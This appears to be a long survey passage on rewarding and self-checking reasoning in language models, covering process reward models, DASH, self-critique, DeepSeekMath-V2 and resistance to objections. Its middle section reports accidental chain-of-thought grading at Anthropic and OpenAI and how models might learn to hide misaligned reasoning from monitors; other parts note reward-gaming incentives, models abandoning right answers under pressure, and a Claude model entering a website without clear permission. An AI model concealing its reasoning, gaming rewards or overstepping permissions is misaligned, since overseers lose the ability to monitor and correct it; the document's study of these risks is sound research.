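Most process reward models treat a chain as spoiled after its first error. That suits short solutions, but long reasoning often contains mistakes that the model later corrects, and a good reward should distinguish those from mistakes that remain. Gan and colleagues' method, reasoning state propagation, estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning. The repair probability β is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If g is the probability that the reasoning currently contains no unresolved error, then

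g_t = g_{t−1} · (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_{t−1}) · β_t

with g₀ = 1. Here is a chain that makes a mistake in its second step and corrects it in the third:

| Step | α | β | g | g if repair were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The formula also lets the process reward model learn from labels on whole solutions, which are easier to collect than labels on each step. The final g depends on every α and β before it, so a label for whether the whole solution is correct can adjust the estimates for all the steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and three times as many solutions with only a final label.

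They then trained a model with the scores, using them only when every rollout failed, as VeriGate does. Before training, the model averaged 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Step scores used when all rollouts fail | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 63.0% |
| A process reward model trained only on human step labels | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3% |
| Reasoning state propagation without repair | 63.2% |
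| Reasoning state propagation | 65.4% |

Of the seven process reward models compared, four produced a worse model than GRPO alone and two made almost no difference. Even a fallback that is used sparingly therefore depends on the quality of its scores.

The full method's advantage over GRPO comes from the AIME, where its accuracy was 38.9% compared with 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks together, it did slightly worse than GRPO. The paper reports averaging 16 attempts per problem, but every AIME score in the table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests far fewer attempts. If each score comes from 90 attempts in total, the full method succeeded 35 times and GRPO 21 times. That difference may well be real, but it is weak evidence that the full method is better.

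### Credit by segment

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, avoid process reward models altogether. Their method, DASH, uses the fact that a reasoning model often states an answer, for example with "the answer is 12", and then keeps going. A program finds these statements, checks each against the answer key and divides the chain into segments between them. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model states 15, 12, 12 and finally 9. GRPO would penalize every token of this chain equally. DASH treats it like this:

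| Segment | Credit |
|---|---|
| Up to the first answer, 15 | Slightly positive, because the chain later found the right answer |
| From 15 to 12 | Positive |
| From 12 to 12 | Positive but smaller, since it only confirms |
| From 12 to 9 | Negative, growing toward the end up to three times the normal size |

A chain that finds the correct answer and then loses it also gets partial credit as a whole, with more credit the later it loses the answer. It therefore scores above chains that never found the answer and below correct ones.

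DASH targets answer loss more directly than any other training method so far. It marks the exact passage where the complete chain went wrong, whereas JET, described under length penalties, rewards a copy of the chain that ends early. DASH also rewards the step from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shouldn't discourage useful corrections.

DASH produced modest gains. On a 4B model, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 57.0% to 57.5% when the researchers added DASH to GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when they added it to Dr. GRPO. Two other models gained 1.5 and 4.1 points over GRPO. According to the paper's conclusion, DASH had the best accuracy on the 2025 AIME, where lost answers were most common, but the table shows 50.3% for Dr. GRPO alone and 47.5% with DASH. Removing any one of four components from the GRPO-based version lowered its accuracy below that of plain GRPO. Without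 partial credit for the whole chain, it scored 54.6%, so the segments alone did not produce the improvement.

Lee and colleagues also counted signs of unproductive reasoning, including repetition, hedging, abandoned approaches and contradictions. They used these counts only to analyze the results, not to calculate the reward. That was probably wise, since a model that loses reward for writing "wait" can just stop writing the word. Compared with the model trained with Dr. GRPO, the one trained with DASH abandoned an approach 41% less often and hedged 14% less, in responses of almost the same length. It also pointed out contradictions 13% more often, which the researchers interpreted as better self-correction. Accuracy rose on two of the three benchmarks where contradictions became more common, but fell on the third, the 2025 AIME.

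DASH only works on tasks in which a model states checkable answers along the way, which excludes most work by agents. It also can't distinguish derived answers from guesses. The solution that turned 256 into 32 would count as a success, and a model could in principle earn partial credit by naming many candidate answers.

### The risk of grading thoughts

In all of these methods, the reward depends on what the model writes in its chain of thought. For mathematics, it mostly depends on whether the arithmetic and logic are correct. A developer who wanted to train away rationalization might also have a grader lower the reward for biased or dishonest thoughts. But this can teach the model to stop writing such thoughts down while it continues to rationalize, which would make the problem harder to detect. An outcome reward doesn't correct bad reasoning directly, but it gives the model less reason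 to hide it.

OpenAI's policy is not to penalize misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*. Anthropic says in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought, apart from filtering some fine-tuning data. But both companies disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally graded chains of thought.

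At Anthropic, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but finds it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning without showing it or at keeping secrets.

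Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well after the company replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. This test can't detect thoughts that the model never wrote down. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies on the weaker claim that a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning without that reasoning showing up in the text.

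*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the research organization Redwood Research, is more critical. It lists an earlier error in Opus 4.6's training, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, and a case with Opus 4 that it attributes to unclear priorities. It argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that 100 random ones all lack it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of inputs. A better check at scale is to alter only the chain of thought in many recorded episodes and see whether the reward changes.

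Redwood Research worries less about these models than about the same carelessness with more dangerous ones. It also doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suggests instead that Claude does not separate its thinking sharply from its answers, so rewards for good-looking answers also shape the thinking.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. It found that the language models used to grade several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to their chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure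 of monitorability stayed about the same over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure.

OpenAI shared a draft with outside reviewers, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only there. Since 1.5% of rollouts were affected, that would be 15 in a million, far too few to show up in the average scores. (The review gives a figure ten times as high.) The model could still learn to stop mentioning it without any change in the general measure of monitorability.

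Whether so little pressure is enough to change a chain of thought depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. OpenAI ran experiments on when grading causes such changes, and all but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models had. But these experiments tracked properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions might disappear with less or more grading than those properties take to change. Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed signs of misaligned goals or something similar. It thinks such a model would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it took one. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with its goals.

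Keeping graders away from the chain of thought would not remove the problem entirely, because developers train new models partly on text from old ones, and a model can inherit the habits of a predecessor whose thoughts were graded. Anthropic says that the models behind Mythos Preview's early training data descend from some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Better base models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

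## Self-critique and self-verification

A process reward model judges reasoning from outside. A model can also judge its own reasoning, either by rechecking steps as it goes or by taking a second look at a finished answer. Suppose a share p of the first answers is right, critique repairs a share c of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share h of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) · c − p · h

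With p = 0.8, c = 0.2 and h = 0.05, critique repairs 4 answers in every 100 and spoils 4, so the change is zero. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate. The break-even ratio is p / (1 − p), which rises steeply as the model gets better:

| First answers that are right | c / h must exceed | Highest h that does no harm if c = 0.2 |
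|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 5% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

The same critic can therefore help on hard questions and do damage on easy ones.

### The cost of rejecting correct steps

A related condition holds for checks on single steps. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derived this condition and tested it on tiny transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that multiplied integers and solved Sudoku puzzles without natural language. After each step, the model labels the step "correct" or "incorrect". If the label is "incorrect", the model discards the step and tries again.

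Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the model rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The step it eventually accepts is right with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

If a model gets 90% of steps right (μ = 0.9), and its verifier rejects 30% of correct steps (e₋ = 0.3) and accepts 40% of wrong ones (e₊ = 0.4), then 0.63 / 0.67, or 94%, of accepted steps are correct. The chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 54%, even though the verifier is poor. Yu and colleagues prove that checking helps whenever e₋ + e₊ is below 1, so the verifier only has to be better than random guessing.

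The proof assumes unlimited attempts, so a model that rejects a right step only has to try again, whereas one that changes a right answer to a wrong one on a second look loses it. In the example, accepting ten steps takes about 15 attempts. If e₋ were 0.8 and e₊ were 0.1, the chance that all ten were right would be slightly higher, at 58%, but accepting ten steps would take about 53 attempts, and a model with a limited number would often run out. A rejection can also indicate that the model is bad at this kind of step, which makes the next try less likely to succeed and the limit on e₋ stricter.

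In the experiments, reflection improved accuracy as long as the models seldom rejected correct steps. The smallest multiplication model often rejected them, and its accuracy fell sharply. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then raised accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but mostly by making the models more lenient, so that they rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues think this happens because needless rejections use up the limited number of steps in training, and because a shift toward leniency is easy to learn. These models are far smaller than any language model, and whether outcome rewards have the same effect on large ones is unknown.

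### What rechecks accomplish

Large reasoning models recheck their work constantly. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured what comes of it in four open models on competition mathematics, with GPT-5 as the classifier:

1. They split each chain of thought at line breaks. GPT-5 marked a step as reflective only if it explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning. Often about a third of all steps qualified.
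2. GPT-5 then read each reflective step in context and labeled it a rethink, which changes the approach, or a recheck, which tests an earlier result.
3. A recheck counted as corrective only if the earlier result was wrong and the recheck replaced it with a right one. Every other recheck counted as confirmatory.

Between 85% and 95% of rechecks were confirmatory. A human expert labeled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88.7% of them. The expert classed 428 of 482 rechecks (89%) as confirmatory. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up a larger share of reflection on the easier benchmarks, where mistakes are less likely.

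Some of the nine in ten rechecks classed as confirmatory reaffirm a wrong result. Those rechecks were needed, but they failed to catch the error. Rechecking can also be useful even when few rechecks lead to a correction. If a chain contains ten rechecks and one in ten fixes an error, the model fixes one error per chain on average.

Suppressing the rechecks gives a better idea of their value. Long and colleagues built a library of 10,000 past rechecks, each labeled as necessary or unnecessary. When a small classifier detects that the model is starting a recheck, the system looks up the 30 most similar cases. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the result needs no further checking. The researchers compared this with suppressing every recheck. The accuracies are averages over five benchmarks:

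| Model | No suppression | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression | Tokens saved, all / selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11.4% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 11.0% / 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 12.7% / 8.9% |

Rechecks were thus worth about 1.4 to 2.5 points of accuracy, for 11% to 13% of the tokens. Selective suppression kept most of that accuracy, and the small gains for two of the models may be chance. (The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing all rechecks. The most that the selective method saved on any benchmark was 16.8%.)

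The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. A bare "No need to check" often triggered another attempt to check, sometimes in a loop, while a sentence that declared the matter settled and moved on usually worked. But the system only predicts from similar passages that a check would find nothing, without testing whether the current result is right, so the model's text can present an unverified result as certain.

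### Training a model to criticize its work

Early attempts at self-correction relied on prompting, with discouraging results. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that asking a model to revise its own answer without outside feedback can lower its accuracy. In the formula, this means h was too high relative to c.

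Training can change both rates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, did this in two stages. The first is self-critique fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem.
2. The same model reads the problem and its answer, and writes a critique that judges the answer and corrects it if necessary.
3. A program compares the outcome with the answer key and discards every critique that got it wrong. Critiques of right and wrong answers both stay in if they reach the correct result.
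4. The researchers fine-tune the model to write the remaining critiques.

The model writes all the text itself, so no stronger model has to supply criticism. The best mix had 1,000 critiques that fixed a wrong answer and 500 that confirmed a right one, though other mixes scored within 1.5 points of it.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, another language model reads the whole chain of thought and scores its reflection from 0 to 10. If the reflection calls a right step wrong or a wrong step right, the score can't exceed 2. Finding and fixing an error earns 6 to 8, and checking by a different method or breaking out of a loop can earn 9 or 10. This score is combined with an outcome reward. The rubric has no obvious score for a chain with no mistakes and no need for checks, so it could encourage the model to add unnecessary checks, or to make errors and then fix them. Grading the chain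 of thought directly also creates risks for monitoring.

These are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA's science questions. The self-distilled models trained on the same number of their own correct solutions instead of critiques:

| Model | Before | Self-distilled | Self-critique fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% | not run |
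| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% | not run |

Learning to critique solutions helped the larger models more than learning to imitate correct ones, but it barely helped the smallest. The benefit of adding the reflection score to ordinary reinforcement learning is less clear. On the 2024 AIME, the DeepScaleR model levelled off at 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both, but the finished model's score in the paper's main table is 44.2%.

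Wang and colleagues also tested the 7B model purely as a critic. It read answers by a different model to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, of which 7 were right and 23 wrong:

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterward (23.3% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 20.0% |
| After self-critique fine-tuning | 4 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 33.3% |
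| After reinforcement learning | 9 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 50.0% |

Before training, the critic did more harm than good, even though it was already a reasoning model. After training, it corrected 39% of wrong answers (c = 0.39) and spoiled about 14% of right ones (h = 1/7). These rates raise accuracy when most answers are wrong. If 80% of the answers were right, they would change accuracy by 0.2 · 0.39 − 0.8 · 1/7, a loss of about 3.6 points. This is only an illustration, because the estimate of h is very rough, based on one spoiled answer out of seven. Still, a test with a starting accuracy of 23.3% can't show that the critic is safe to use on a strong model's answers.

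The test also doesn't measure self-critique, since another model wrote the answers. The fully trained 7B model solves 63.1% of the same problems from scratch, but only 50.0% when it starts from the other model's solution. Reading a wrong solution apparently made the problems harder.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Wang and colleagues could filter critiques because every problem had a known final answer. A proof has no final answer to check, so a grader has to read the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to judge them. When the starting model wrote and evaluated a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

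Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score s′. If its response has the right format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

With this reward, a verifier gets full marks for correctly scoring a flawed proof 0, even if it invented the flaws it describes. So the researchers added meta-verification, a check on the criticisms. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the problems were real and justified the score, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the predicted grade raised the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while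 its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate.

The proof generator came last. It writes a proof and then an evaluation of that proof with its own score s′. If s is now the verifier's score and m the grade for the quality of the self-evaluation, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

With a self-evaluation that earns full marks (m = 1), the rewards are:

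| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that fails gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. An ordinary outcome reward would treat both cases alike. A correct proof gets a much higher reward than an admitted failure, so the model does best if it looks for flaws and fixes them before it finishes. The prompt also allows the model to present problems it could not resolve.

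The honesty term, though, trains the model to give a verdict rather than a calibrated confidence. If a proof is either perfect or worthless and the model thinks it is 60% likely to be perfect, a self-score of 1 earns 0.24 · 0.6 = 0.144 on average and a self-score of 0.5 earns 0.12, so the model gets more reward when its score leaves out its doubt.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported problems are real. A proof gets a low score if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave it that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis finds a real problem. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, no human labeled any proofs.

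At test time, the finished model checks its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it writes 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and revises the best ones using the criticisms. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and when it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

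That last result is the best evidence here that a model can learn honest self-assessment of long arguments. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the honesty term, so they can't say how much that term contributed to the result.

### Noticing an error without revising the answer

A model can register an error internally without correcting it in its text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's chain of thought and let it continue. Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the error led to a wrong conclusion in the chain of thought, but the model still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of cases and gave the right final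 answer after a wrong conclusion in 20.1%.

The silent corrections persisted on new, unpublished problems, and also when the researchers hid the question during the final answer, so neither remembering the answers nor solving the problem again from scratch seems sufficient to explain them. These successes are odd because a reader of the chain would have expected the wrong answer.

The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from injected ones. When a chain on the original grade-school problems reached a wrong conclusion without an injected error, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Phan and colleagues infer that models rarely use their ability to criticize unless someone injects an error. A simpler explanation is a selection effect. Injected errors occur in problems the model can usually solve, while its own errors occur in problems that are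 too hard for it, where it is also least able to notice them.

The researchers then subtracted the average activations of normal runs from those of runs with silent corrections, and steered models along the resulting direction. This improved the models' detection of errors in other solutions by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark, and steering the opposite way made it worse. Qwen3-4B's final accuracy with injected errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were mostly small or absent. Qwen3-4B also became somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions. A stronger tendency to criticize can raise both c and h.

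Yin and colleagues found the same gap in another way. In the method they started from, a model writes a response, and a frozen copy of the model that has also seen the correct solution assigns a probability to each next token. Training moves the model toward the copy's probabilities. At the end of wrong responses, the copy gave a 94.5% probability to stopping there, even though it had seen the correct solution. Where the model had written a word such as "Wait", the copy gave that word a probability of only 22.0%.

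To fix this, the researchers replace the copy with the latest version of the model after every round, so that any skill at revising carries over into the next round's guidance. The copy's probability of stopping after a wrong answer then fell from 90.4% to 41.3%. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% on four competition benchmarks, compared with 30.4% for the model trained with a frozen copy. Much of this difference depends on allowing long responses. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the gain over a frozen-copy model given extra computation at test time was 6.6 points. More revision also made responses longer, so the researchers trained the model on shorter rewrites of its own correct solutions, which cut length by 7.8%.

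### Defending a right answer

Criticism often comes from a user or another agent, and it may be wrong. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested how models respond when 17 challengers, including leading commercial models, object to their answers to 327 questions. When its answer was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B kept that answer only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B 93.2%.

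Training for accuracy alone improved the first answers but not this behavior. Neither did SCoRe, an earlier method of training self-correction. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method has the model play both sides:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, whether or not it is right. It does not see the answer key, and training never rewards this part.
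3. The model reads the objection, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

The reward covers the model's first answer, its ruling on the objection and its final answer. It equally penalizes abandoning a right answer and rejecting a correct objection, since penalizing only one would teach the model to be stubborn or to give in.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong objection | Yielded to a right objection | Odds ratio |
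|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

After training, the models keep their answers much more often when challenged, and they reject nearly half of all correct objections. To check whether they also judge objections better, we can divide the odds of keeping a right answer by the odds of keeping a wrong one. A model equally likely to keep either would score 1. Qwen3-8B's odds ratio rose from 6.0 before training to (0.889 / 0.111) / (0.467 / 0.533) = 9.1 after, so it also got better at telling good objections from bad ones.

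Whether the new balance is an improvement depends on who is objecting. At Qwen3-8B's rates, the trained model does better than the old version if it was right in more than about 46% of the disagreements in which one side had the correct answer. The old version might be preferable if only experts are objecting. Overall, final accuracy rose by 12.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 15.4 for Gemma-2, and nearly all of the gain came from better handling of objections rather than better first answers. Training with objections from a larger model worked no better than training with the model's own. All the questions had checkable answers. The main tests had a single round of argument, so they provide little evidence about how the models respond to a user who keeps insisting.

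### Shared blind spots and independent checks

More self-critique can't correct a model's false belief, because the model uses that belief both when it writes an answer and when it checks it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. Self-critique also can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Debate between several models does not necessarily help either, because similar models tend to agree on the same mistakes.

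A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a critic misses 30% of errors. If every miss were independent, three critics would all miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. But suppose that 20% of errors come from a misconception that all copies of the model share, so that every critic misses them, and that each critic misses 12.5% of the rest. Each one still misses 30% overall, but the share that all three miss is

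0.2 + 0.8 · 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

Adding sixty more critics would leave it at 20%. For the same reason, passing 64 checks by DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a proof has no careless slips, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't rest on a misunderstanding built into the model. Human experts had to confirm the competition results. The same limit affected the unreleased Claude model when it tested whether the internet was real.

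A check is independent if it can reject an answer that the model is confident in. In mathematics, the strictest such check is formal proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that check proofs written in a formal language, and Shao and colleagues note that a proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. The result doesn't depend on the model's opinion of the proof or on how persuasively it is written. Formal proof used to take a lot of computation, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, needed it to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Seed-Prover formally proved five of six problems, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose.

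The checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the model misreads the problem when formalizing it, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Software tests have the same limitation, and the model must also work out why a test failed. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive an accurate error message and still attribute the error to the wrong part of the program.

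Even so, if a revision can replace the first answer only when an independent check favors it, h falls close to zero, and even rare repairs raise accuracy. This works only where such a check exists. No program could have determined whether Claude Opus 4.7 had permission to enter a real company's website, but the model could have stopped and asked the operator, who knew.
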